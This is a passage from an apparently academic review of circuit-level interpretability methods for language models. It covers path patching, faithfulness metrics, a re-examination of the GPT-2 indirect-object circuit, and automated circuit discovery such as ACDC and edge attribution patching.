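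The wider standard requires a control that resembles the tested intervention but carries no information about the variable. Here the controls were a direction fitted the same way but with scrambled option labels, and a random direction matched to the natural variation in activations. The real direction passed if it had a clear effect and the control's effect was reliably less than half as large.

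None of the three main models passed. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing v moved the probabilities for the explanation's first word 0.28% as far as changing the expert's choice did. Erasing the random direction had a smaller effect, but erasing the scrambled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect of erasing v. Qwen3-1.7B showed no clear effect, and the effect in Qwen3-8B was only about 0.01%. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed when Eftekharizadeh installed the other value, with an effect of about 0.05%. But the edits along v were roughly three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those along the random one. Directions of equal length can produce unequal edits because activations vary more along some directions than others.

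The test changed only one direction at one token and could miss information spread more widely, so these failures don't show that the explanations ignore the expert. Eftekharizadeh therefore treats a failure as "not established" and does not increase the strength of the change to look for a larger effect.

Another test in the study copied whole component activations from the answering run into the explaining run. The explanation's probabilities moved by almost the same amount, 0.194 or 0.189, whichever option the expert had named. The copied activations came from a real run, but the prompts had different lengths, so activations from the expert's sentence were placed at the positions of unrelated words. After Eftekharizadeh matched the lengths with a neutral sentence, the difference between the two sources was −0.0017, indistinguishable from zero.

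## Path patching and interventions on connections

Silencing the neuron ALML can show that the worm's reflex depends on it, but ALML signals to several other cells, and silencing it stops its signals to all of them. To find out which of these cells carries the signal towards the muscles, a neuroscientist would have to block one connection and leave the others working. Mutual manipulability and its revision don't require this, since both test parts one at a time. But a mechanism is a set of parts organised in a particular way, and the same parts connected differently might do something else. Patching a component has the same limitation. It changes what every later component receives, so a large effect doesn't show which of them pass the component's influence on to the answer.

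### A network as a graph of connections

The residual stream is a running total, so the input to any component B is a sum:

input to B = initial token vector + output of A₁ + output of A₂ + …

where A₁, A₂ and so on are the components before B. Researchers treat each term as a connection, or edge, from an earlier component to B. They can then change what B receives from A₁ while every other component still receives A₁'s normal output.

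This produces a dense graph. Pythia-70M, a small language model, has six layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP layer, and every component connects to every component in later layers. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) count 1,324 connections among the model's 54 components, the initial vector and the output. Pythia-160M, which has as many layers and heads as GPT-2 small, has 11,467 connections. Testing each connection takes one forward pass, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out, and researchers have to repeat the tests for every pair of prompts.

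Attention heads make connections harder to count because each head uses its input to compute query, key and value vectors. The head compares the query from the current position with keys from that position and earlier ones to set its attention weights, then uses those weights to mix the values from the same positions. An earlier component can therefore affect where a head attends, what it copies, or both, and researchers often treat these as separate connections.

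### The path-patching procedure

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to trace how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. *APP* (2025) still describes it as one of the most widely used techniques for finding circuits, which are subgraphs of a network proposed as the mechanism for one behaviour. The researcher chooses a sender, which is an attention head, and a receiver, which is either the query, key or value input of a later head or the final state of the residual stream. The procedure is:

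1. Run the model on the source prompt and store the sender's output.
2. Run the model on the base prompt and store the output of every head.
3. Run the base again with the sender's output from the source, but freeze every other head at its stored base output. Recompute the MLP layers and the rescaling steps. Record the value that reaches the receiver.
4. Run the base once more with the sender's normal output. Insert the recorded value at the receiver and recompute everything after it.
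5. Compare the result with the unaltered base run.

Freezing the other heads in step 3 isolates the connection. Otherwise, the sender's new output would change the outputs of the heads between it and the receiver, and the receiver would respond to those changes as well. The researcher freezes nothing in step 4, so that the receiver's new value has its normal effects.

When the receiver is the final state of the residual stream, the procedure measures the sender's direct effect on the output, excluding any influence that passes through later heads. Which effects count as direct depends on which components the researcher freezes. Wang and colleagues recomputed the MLP layers instead of freezing them, so their "direct" connection between two heads includes routes through the MLP layers between them.

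These terms differ from the natural direct and indirect effects in mediation analysis. A head's natural indirect effect includes all the effects that changing the prompt has through that head, whether the head acts on the output directly or through later heads.

### One sender and two receivers

Suppose head A outputs 1 on "The keys" and −1 on "The key". Two later heads read its output, with B = 2A and C = 5A. The logit difference between "are" and "is" is y = A + B, so y is 3 on "The keys" and −3 on "The key". The table shows what happens when a researcher copies A's value from "The keys" into a run on "The key".

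| What the researcher patches | B | C | y | Effect on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2 | −5 | −3 | – |
| Component A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Connection from A to the output | −2 | −5 | −1 | 2 |
| Connection from A to B | 2 | −5 | 1 | 4 |
| Connection from A to C | −2 | 5 | −3 | 0 |

A's total effect of 6 consists of a direct effect of 2 and an indirect effect of 4 through B. C responds to A more strongly than B does, but C has no influence on the answer. A researcher who measured only how much each receiver changed would wrongly pick C, so path patching measures the effect at the output.

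The effects add up in this example because every step is linear, but components in real models can interact, so the effects of separate patches may not add up to the effect of patching everything together. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measures this interaction for whole components as the effect of a breaking patch minus the effect of a restoring patch. The interaction tends to be small when the two prompts are similar. On subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differed in one word, breaking and restoring ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996). For indirect object identification in GPT-2 medium, with source prompts that contained three unrelated names, the correlation was only 0.15.

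### From a connection to a whole path

A single connection can belong to many paths from prompt to answer. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, show how to separate them. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to the stream. Its output is f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x. The input x appears four times, once for each path, so each appearance can have its own label:

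output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Patching the component f₀ changes both x₁ and x₃. Changing only x₃ tests the path that runs through f₀ and then f₁. In a deeper network, the researcher tests a single path by making a separate copy of a component for each route that leaves it.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use path patching to test claims about which paths matter. They patch every path that the claim leaves out and check whether the behaviour persists. One of their tests concerns induction, the tendency to continue a repeated sequence as it continued before. If "Nathan" appears in a text as the tokens "N" and "athan", the model will predict "athan" after a later "N". In the simplest account, a first-layer head records at "athan" that the previous token was "N", and a second-layer head at the later "N" finds this record and copies "athan".

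They tested this account on a two-layer model with no MLP layers. On their scale, 0% is as inaccurate as claiming that the model's two induction heads don't matter, and 100% is a perfect match. The simple account scored 28.2%. Adding routes through other first-layer heads and letting the model match several recent tokens raised the score to 55.2%. It reached 73.5% when they also added paths that let one head copy words likely to recur, whether or not the preceding words matched. The simple account identified the right induction heads but left out many routes into them. Patching those heads as whole components would not have shown that these routes were missing.

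A high score still doesn't show that the list of paths is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical components. If there are five, any three reproduce the result perfectly, although the network uses all five.

### Links that do not form a chain

Testing whole paths takes a lot of computation, so researchers often test connections separately and chain together the ones that pass. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Aaron Mueller argues that this is risky because counterfactual dependence is not transitive. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

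The same can happen in a network when A influences the output by two routes that cancel. Let A be 1 or −1 as before, with B = 2A and y = B − 2A. Patching the connection from A to B raises y by 4, and patching the connection from A to the output lowers it by 4. Patching A as a whole has no effect. The chain through B is real, and patching single connections reveals an influence that patching the whole component would miss.

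Link-by-link tests can also suggest a chain that doesn't exist, because a component's output is a vector and can encode several values at once. Suppose B outputs two numbers, each 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. B gets the first from A and the second directly from the prompt. A later head C outputs twice the second number and doesn't use the first. The logit difference y is B's first number plus C's output. The researcher again copies values from "The keys" into "The key".

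| What the researcher patches | What C receives from B | C | y | Effect on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, −1) | −2 | −3 | – |
| Connection from A to B | (1, −1) | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| Connection from B to C | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Connection from C to the output | (−1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Whole path from A through B and C | (1, −1) | −2 | −3 | 0 |

All three connections matter, but no information flows from A through B to C. The information B receives from A leaves B by another route, and the information C uses does not come from A.

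Mueller cites the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's conditions for inferring a chain from A through B to C. The inference is safe if every route from A to C passes through B and A can make B take any of its possible values. Mueller expects single heads and neurons to meet these conditions rarely. The whole residual stream at the end of a layer is a suitable bottleneck, but identifying it as part of the mechanism explains very little. Mueller therefore advises reading each connection in a circuit as a local claim that implies nothing about components that aren't directly connected.

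An ordinary patch uses one pair of activations to test both halves of causal betweenness. But when a researcher tests each link of a longer chain from A through B to C separately, the change A causes in B may not be the change in B that affects C. To test whether they are the same, the researcher has to patch along the whole path.

In *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) respond to Mueller's argument by searching for whole paths in GPT-2 small. For each prompt, they remove connections that the model can lose without changing its top prediction. They then look for paths that often survive on prompts that require a skill, such as induction, but not on altered versions of those prompts. This goes further than listing connections, but a path counts as surviving if all its connections do, so a path whose connections matter for unrelated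 reasons could still pass.

Measuring effects only at the final output can also hide useful connections. Mueller describes a circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, in which a feature that promotes the next item seemed to have no incoming connections. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of on the model's answer, and found earlier features that respond to particular numbers, then to lists of numbers, then to increasing sequences. Including such local connections makes the graph much larger, and parts of it may have little to do with the behaviour.

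### How the choice of intervention changes the score

Researchers usually judge a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when they ablate everything outside it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. They then varied the method one choice at a time.

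Wang and colleagues described their indirect-object circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. With mean ablation, the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages clearly lowered the score for heads, but the drop for connections was not significant. Ablating at every token position, rather than only at those specified in the circuit's description, also lowered the score.

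The score even depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of percent on a few real prompts, so a good average can hide large errors in both directions.

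Miller and colleagues also studied a small transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information and breaks the program, while patching from another input leaves it intact. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under patching. They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task, which fits the philosophical point that a part is relevant only to a particular phenomenon.

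Later studies have found the same sensitivity. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a token from earlier in a random sequence. They tested each circuit both with only its selected connections and with every outgoing connection of any component that had at least one selected. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher with the extra connections. A circuit can therefore appear to explain a behaviour with the help of connections it doesn't include.

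In Miller and colleagues' comparison, testing connections gave a higher score than testing components, but the two results are compatible. Ablation can raise the logit difference above the full model's by removing influences that favour the wrong answer, whereas accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Testing connections is more precise, but it doesn't always produce a lower score.

The type of ablation still matters. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests its circuits by patching in activations from a contrasting prompt. When it used average activations instead, its circuits for completing the descriptions of Python functions had an accuracy of 0 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B but 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B. Circuits seemed to be more sensitive to the type of ablation when a larger share of connections was ablated. This is especially a problem for small circuits, because testing them means ablating nearly the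 whole graph.

### Evidence from the weights

Researchers can also look for connections without running the model on any prompt. A head writes to the residual stream through one matrix and reads from it through others. Multiplying the sender's output matrix by the receiver's query, key or value matrix shows what the receiver could read from the sender's output. If the sender writes only to the first coordinate of the stream and the receiver reads only the second, the product is zero and the receiver cannot read the sender's output on any prompt. Patching could establish this only for the prompts tested. However, the sender could still slightly change the size of what the receiver reads, because the rescaling step before each layer depends on the whole stream.

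A large product of the sender's and receiver's weights does not show that the network uses the connection. The sender may never produce the output that the receiver's weights could pick up, the receiver may attend to a different position, or later components may not use the result. The weights also don't show whether the connection's activity changes with the prompt.

The two kinds of evidence complement each other. Wang and colleagues used weights to check that the name movers copy names. They calculated what each name mover would write if it attended entirely to a given name, and found that the name was among the five most favoured tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This shows what the heads do with a name they attend to, but not which name they attend to in a given sentence. Wang and colleagues left out similar checks for some of the circuit's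 other heads for lack of time.

### Organisation as something to test

Experiments on connections extend the philosophical criterion from a mechanism's parts to its organisation. A researcher can block a signal that normally passes from component A to component B, or add it when the prompt doesn't produce it, and see whether the model's answer changes. These interventions are the inhibition and stimulation described in CR1i and CR1e, applied to one connection instead of a whole component.

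Intervening on connections could help with specificity, since Li and Subramani found that circuits made of heads and MLP layers overlap heavily between tasks. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that circuits for different tasks in Gemma-3-12B share considerably more of their components than of their connections, and interprets this as the same parts working along partly different routes. But some of the gap may come from the search itself. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their search on new examples of the same task in Pythia-1.4B, pairs of circuits shared on average only 39% of their combined connections. Low overlap between tasks is therefore weak evidence that their circuits are organised differently, unless repeated searches on one task produce much higher overlap.

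Matching is also harder to satisfy for a connection than for a component. In a normal run, A sends the same output to every component that reads it. If B and C both read A, patching only the connection from A to B gives them different versions of that output, and a later component that compares B with C may respond to the mismatch.

The number of paths is a more basic obstacle. At each of Pythia-70M's six layers, a path can skip the layer or pass through one of nine components, which gives 10⁶ (one million) paths. Pythia-160M has 14¹² (about 57 trillion), even without counting token positions or separating queries, keys and values. Miller and colleagues left out path-level experiments because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. Researchers therefore have to choose which paths to test, and they could easily miss a mechanism spread thinly over thousands of paths.

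Even a successful path patch doesn't show what information the connection carries or how the receiving component uses it. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a study of a network that classifies sprays of particles from collisions, found that three heads in the second layer had negative direct effects, between −1.13 and −2.95. It infers that these heads' activations are meaningful only in combination with a signal from an earlier head, so patching them in alone causes a mismatch. A negative effect could also mean that a head pushes the network away from the correct answer, and the number alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

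To test a claim about what a message means, we have to predict which messages are interchangeable. If the message from A to B carries only the information that the subject is plural, then the message from a run on "The keys" should work just as well in a run on "The doors". *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a similar standard. Any two values that supposedly have the same meaning should be interchangeable, and the model should still work when an irrelevant component is set to any value it takes on ordinary text. In early experiments, the second requirement alone was much harder to meet than mean ablation, so the study used mean ablation.

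## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, test by test

In 2022, Wang and colleagues combined ablation, patching and tests of connections to explain how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. Their study is a good case for checking how much of the criterion a careful investigation covers. GPT-2 small is far weaker than current models, and later work has revised some of the findings, but researchers still use the circuit as a reference point. *CircuitKIT* (2026) calls indirect-object identification the most-replicated task in circuit discovery and checks six automated search methods against the heads that Wang and colleagues named.

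### The task and the proposed algorithm

The task tests whether the model can predict the name of the person who receives something. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should predict "Mary", the indirect object. The main wrong answer is the subject, "John", which appears twice. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, with either name first. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time. The indirect object's logit was higher by 3.56 on average.

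Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names, discards any name that appears more than once, and outputs the remaining name. They attributed these steps to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. In their notation, 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

- **Previous-token heads** (2.2, 4.11) copy information about "John" to the token after its first appearance.
- **Duplicate-token heads** (0.1, 0.10, 3.0) act at the second "John" and signal that the name has appeared before.
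- **Induction heads** (5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9) send the same signal, using the information that the previous-token heads left behind.
- **S-inhibition heads** (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10; the S stands for "subject") carry the signal to the last token, where it steers the name movers away from "John".
- **Name movers** (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.
- **Negative name movers** (10.7, 11.10) lower the score of the name they attend to.
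- **Backup name movers** (9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9) promote the right name when the name movers are missing.

Many of the experiments needed prompts on which the task makes no sense. Wang and colleagues made these "ABC prompts" by using three different names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". They copied activations from these prompts for path patching and averaged activations over them for mean ablation. Averaging over the original prompts would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, because every original prompt repeats one.

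### The evidence for each class of head

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output. They first found the heads that affect it directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on. The table compares their 2022 experiments with the parts of the revised criterion.

| Class | Inhibition: effect on logit difference | Stimulation | Input contrast | Matched values | Connections tested |
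|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Falls | Not tested | Attention recorded, no control prompt | Real values from ABC prompts | To the output |
| Negative name movers | Rises | Not tested | Attention recorded, no control prompt | Real values from ABC prompts | To the output |
| S-inhibition | Falls from 3.55 to −3.16 | The same patch makes the model prefer the other name | Attention noted when both names repeat | Real values from prompts that call for the behaviour | To the name movers' queries |
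| Duplicate-token | Falls | Not tested | Attention recorded on random tokens | Real values, patched jointly with induction heads | To the S-inhibition heads' values and keys |
| Induction | Falls | Not tested | Attention recorded on random tokens | Real values, patched jointly with duplicate-token heads | To the S-inhibition heads' values and keys |
| Previous-token | Falls | Not tested | Attention recorded on random tokens | Real values from ABC prompts | To the induction heads' keys |
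| Backup name movers | Falls, once the name movers are gone | Not tested | Attention recorded, no control prompt | Real values from ABC prompts | To the output |

The stimulation column is nearly empty. Wang and colleagues did calculate from the weights what each name mover head would add to the residual stream if it attended to a given name, but this doesn't show whether the model would then answer with that name.

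The input contrasts are also weak. On the original prompts, the name movers put an average of 59% of their attention on the correct name, and the S-inhibition heads put 51% of theirs on the second "John". Without the same measurements on a matched prompt that has no repeated name, these figures don't show that the heads respond to the repetition.

Wang and colleagues tested the earlier heads on sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeats the first. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended most to the previous token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that behaved most like induction heads, and heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to earlier copies of the current token. Head 0.10 did not stand out on this test, although it did attend to earlier copies of repeated names in ordinary text. These recordings support Wang and colleagues' labels for the heads, but they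 do not satisfy CR2\* because random tokens contain no indirect object for the model to identify.

The path-patching results partly fill this gap. Since these patches changed the output, every class of heads must respond to the change from the original prompt to the ABC prompt. But the ABC prompt both replaces the names and removes the repetition, so the results don't show which of these differences a head responds to.

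### Patching real values into the S-inhibition heads

The S-inhibition heads received the most thorough test. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads signal both which name is repeated and where its first copy is. To separate the two signals, they copied the heads' outputs from prompts that changed one or both. Swapping "Mary" and "John" in the first clause reverses the position signal but leaves "John" as the repeated name. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" reverses both signals. The table gives the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" on the original prompt after each patch.

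| Name signal copied in | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Original repeated name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Other name in the sentence | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The results are close to 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. Position therefore affects the results more than the name itself does.

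The bottom-right figure comes closest to meeting the whole revised criterion. Its source prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". Patching four heads switches the model from preferring "Mary" to preferring "John" about as strongly. If the model is equally confident on both prompts, the patch moves the logit difference about 94% of the way to its value on the source prompt. The imposed values are ones the heads take when the model performs the task, so the experiment combines inhibition, stimulation and a reasonable match.

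Wang and colleagues then traced the position signal back to the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching a changed position into these heads produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. They patched the two classes of heads together, so the result does not show how much each class contributed.

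They also tested the algorithm by changing the prompt. If the model discards repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model predicted "John" over "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of "John" instead lowered this to 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The experiment supports the idea that repetition matters, but it is weaker evidence about the heads. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis did not cover.

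### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated path patching on the damaged model and found other heads promoting the right name. They labelled eight of these heads backup name movers, though only four closely resembled the originals. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal and saw the logit difference fall from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Removing only one head at a time would therefore understate the importance of both groups.

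### Three tests of the whole circuit

The philosophical criterion tests only one part at a time. Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for sets of parts. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, K a set of heads, and v a single head. C \ K is the circuit without the heads in K, and F(C) is the average logit difference when every head outside C is mean-ablated.

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
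- **Completeness:** for every K ⊆ C, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small.
- **Minimality:** for every v in C, there should be some K ⊆ C \ {v} for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

**Faithfulness** tests whether the circuit is enough by itself. Wang and colleagues report a gap of 0.46 between the circuit's logit difference and the model's, which is 3.56. That gap is 13% of the model's value, so the circuit scores 87%. However, their appendix on minimality gives the full circuit's logit difference as 2.62, which would be only 74% of the model's value, and they do not reconcile the two figures.

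A faithfulness test measures a different kind of sufficiency from the one in CR1e. A stimulation experiment switches on a component without the input that normally activates it, whereas a faithfulness test supplies the normal input and disables the heads outside the proposed circuit. The equivalent experiment in a worm would be to silence every neuron outside the proposed mechanism and then tap the worm.

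The test also leaves all 12 MLP layers working. Removing the first layer reversed the sign of the logit difference, and removing the other 11 together lowered it to −1.1. So 87% measures how well these 26 heads can replace all 144 while the MLP layers, which the circuit doesn't include, keep working.

**Completeness** checks whether removing the same components affects the circuit and the model similarly. Wang and colleagues show why this test is needed with a smaller circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backups, the negative name movers and a few others. Its faithfulness gap is only 0.1, so it reproduces the intact model better than the full circuit does. But when the name movers are removed from both, the model still performs well and the smaller circuit does not.

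In terms of mutual manipulability, the completeness test compares two inhibition experiments, one that knocks out a set of heads in the full model and one that knocks out the same heads in the circuit. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads. These showed only small gaps between the model and the circuit. They then ran a greedy search, repeatedly drawing a random selection of heads and adding the one that widened the gap most. This search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One of the sets it found contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The circuit therefore fails the completeness test, and the failure would have been hard to predict from the heads' roles.

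**Minimality** is a version of CR1i that allows for redundancy. A head can pass even if removing it from the intact circuit does nothing, as long as removing it matters once some other heads are gone. By this rule, each kidney counts as a part because losing it matters once the other is gone.

For head 7.9, K was the other three S-inhibition heads. Removing 7.9 as well lowered the logit difference from 0.92 to 0.24, a change of 19% of the model's original value. For backup head 9.0, the drop was only from 0.45 to 0.41, or about 1%. Wang and colleagues counted every head as passing because each produced a change of at least 1%. With so many possible choices of K, this threshold seems low. The formula also ignores the direction of the change. With the other two name movers already removed, removing 9.6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, and this counted towards passing.

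Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, point out that the three criteria conflict, so a circuit can't always satisfy them all. For example, completeness requires the backup heads, but several of them barely pass minimality.

All three tests remove heads and measure the model's answer. None records how a head responds to the prompt, stimulates a head, or checks whether the ablated values are natural. They also do not test the proposed algorithm, so a circuit could pass all three even if researchers had misunderstood what every head in it does.

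### What later studies confirmed and revised

The main result about the S-inhibition heads has held up well. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, patched heads at the last token between prompts that differ only in which name is repeated. They tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. Patching three of the four S-inhibition heads was enough to make the model prefer the source prompt's answer in more than 90% of pairs. No single head or pair among the model's 144 heads could do this. *Circuit Condensation* reports a lower figure, 64.5%, from a different test of whether patching these heads changes the answer as the algorithm predicts.

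Vaidyanathan and colleagues supplied some of the missing stimulation results by patching in the restoring direction. The duplicate-token and previous-token heads had almost no effect when restored one at a time because, like parts of an AND circuit, they need other heads in the circuit to be active too. They therefore fail CR1e individually, even though removing them does damage. Name mover 9.9 showed the opposite pattern, with breaking patches understating its effect.

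The account of the backup heads has changed more. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested whether these heads are idle until something fails, as the name "backup" suggests. They gradually moved the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 from their values on one prompt to those on a prompt with the names exchanged. At each step, they measured how much ten heads in the next two layers contributed to the right answer. For seven of the ten, the contribution rose in a nearly straight line as the name movers' signal weakened.

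These heads therefore already work against the name movers in an undamaged model, and ablating the name movers weakens that opposition. Head 10.7, one of the negative name movers, had the strongest response, seven times as steep as the next. Much of the apparent repair comes from this head, which normally lowers the correct name's score, lowering it less after ablation. This explanation covers only some of the eight backup heads on the original list. Two showed no clear response, and two others are in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9, where the intervention cannot affect them.

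Ahmad and colleagues also checked whether a name mover's average output, which mean ablation substitutes for its actual output, lies between the head's values on the two prompts of a pair. The average fell outside that range in 8% of pairs for head 9.9 and in 40% for head 9.6. Mean ablation can therefore meet the matching condition well for one head and poorly for another in the same class.

The evidence on completeness is mixed. Gong and colleagues measured how much the logit difference drops when the name movers are removed, both in the full model and in the published circuit. The two drops differed by 0.30. For a less complete version of the circuit, this gap was 0.47, but adding eight heads that their automated method had selected reduced it to 0.24. That is slightly smaller than the published circuit's gap, so the published list may leave out some of the heads that compensate for the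 missing name movers.

*Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) proposes a simpler test of completeness, removing the circuit and measuring how well the rest of the model does the task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran a similar experiment. Patching all 144 heads from ABC prompts lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while patching only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by about 4.7. The remaining heads evidently cannot do the task, and they seem to push the output towards the repeated name. The circuit does well on this test, but the test would not reveal missing heads that push towards the wrong answer.

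Miller and colleagues showed that this circuit's faithfulness score depends on the ablation method. The score may also be hard to improve without losing simplicity. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) searched for indirect-object circuits in a fine-tuned model with the same number of heads and MLP layers as the original. Raising faithfulness above 85–90% required a much larger circuit. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applied the 2022 criteria to a different behaviour and found a similar problem. A set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's preference for the right answer, while a set of 189 heads produced a stronger preference than the intact model. The larger set is complete within the layers studied, but it is not sparse.

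These results matter to anyone who tests automated methods against the 26 heads. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) warns that circuits found by hand may be unreliable as ground truth, and even the list of heads varies between studies. Ahmad and colleagues include 11.6 among the backup name movers, although Wang and colleagues did not. An automated method that finds a head outside the original 26 may be wrong, or it may have found one that the 2022 study missed.

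## Automated circuit discovery and what it leaves untested

Wang and colleagues found their 26 heads through a long series of experiments, using each result to decide what to patch next. Doing this by hand for every connection in GPT-2 small is impractical, because there are 32,491 of them if each head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides the search for a circuit into three steps. The researcher chooses a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure, then represents the network as a graph of units, and finally patches repeatedly to remove whatever the behaviour doesn't need. The paper's algorithm automates only the third step.

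### Removing connections one at a time

The algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), needs clean prompts, a corrupted partner for each, and a threshold τ. It begins with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each component it goes through the incoming connections:

1. Replace what the connection carries on the clean prompt with what it carries on the corrupted one.
2. Measure how far the model's next-token probabilities now are from the intact model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.
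3. If the divergence has grown by less than τ, leave the connection corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore it.

The connections that ACDC keeps form the circuit. GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and ACDC kept 68 connections for this task. An earlier manual study had identified all 68, and they covered all five types of component in that study's circuit.

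Each test is a breaking patch on one connection, and so a form of CR1i. Everything before the tested connection is still intact, so the patch swaps one real value for another. But later components already receive a mixture of clean and corrupted signals that may never occur together naturally.

If two redundant connections each carry enough evidence for the model to predict "are", ACDC discards the one it tests first, because the other compensates, and then has to keep the other. The order of testing therefore determines which connection appears in the circuit. Conmy and colleagues found one case where the order changed their results.

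ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the right answer. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference as the measure, ACDC did not recover the negative name mover heads, because removing them raises that difference. With the KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds.

### Estimating every connection at once

ACDC is slow because it runs the model again for every connection. On ten tasks in GPT-2 small, Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, found that it needed between 3,401 and 19,940 forward passes per task. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effects of the patches instead. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), extends an idea of Neel Nanda's. If e is what a connection carries and M is the measure:

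M(clean, e ← e_corrupted) − M(clean) ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂M/∂e

The gradient ∂M/∂e comes from the clean run. The score is a first-order approximation, which assumes that M changes at a constant rate between the clean value and the corrupted one. Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies all the gradients, however many connections there are. The researcher ranks the connections by the size of their scores and keeps the top k.

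The approximation can be poor. In a small model that completes descriptions of Python functions, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates were only weakly related to the effects of real patches (R² = 0.27) and were roughly twice as large.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) fails completely where the gradient is flat. Suppose a connection carries a value e, and a later component adds 3 × min(e, 1) to the logit difference. If e is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, a real patch lowers the logit difference by 3. EAP estimates an effect of 0, because a small change in e around 2 has no effect. Using KL divergence from the intact model as the metric causes this problem for every connection at once. The intact model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so all the gradients there are zero.

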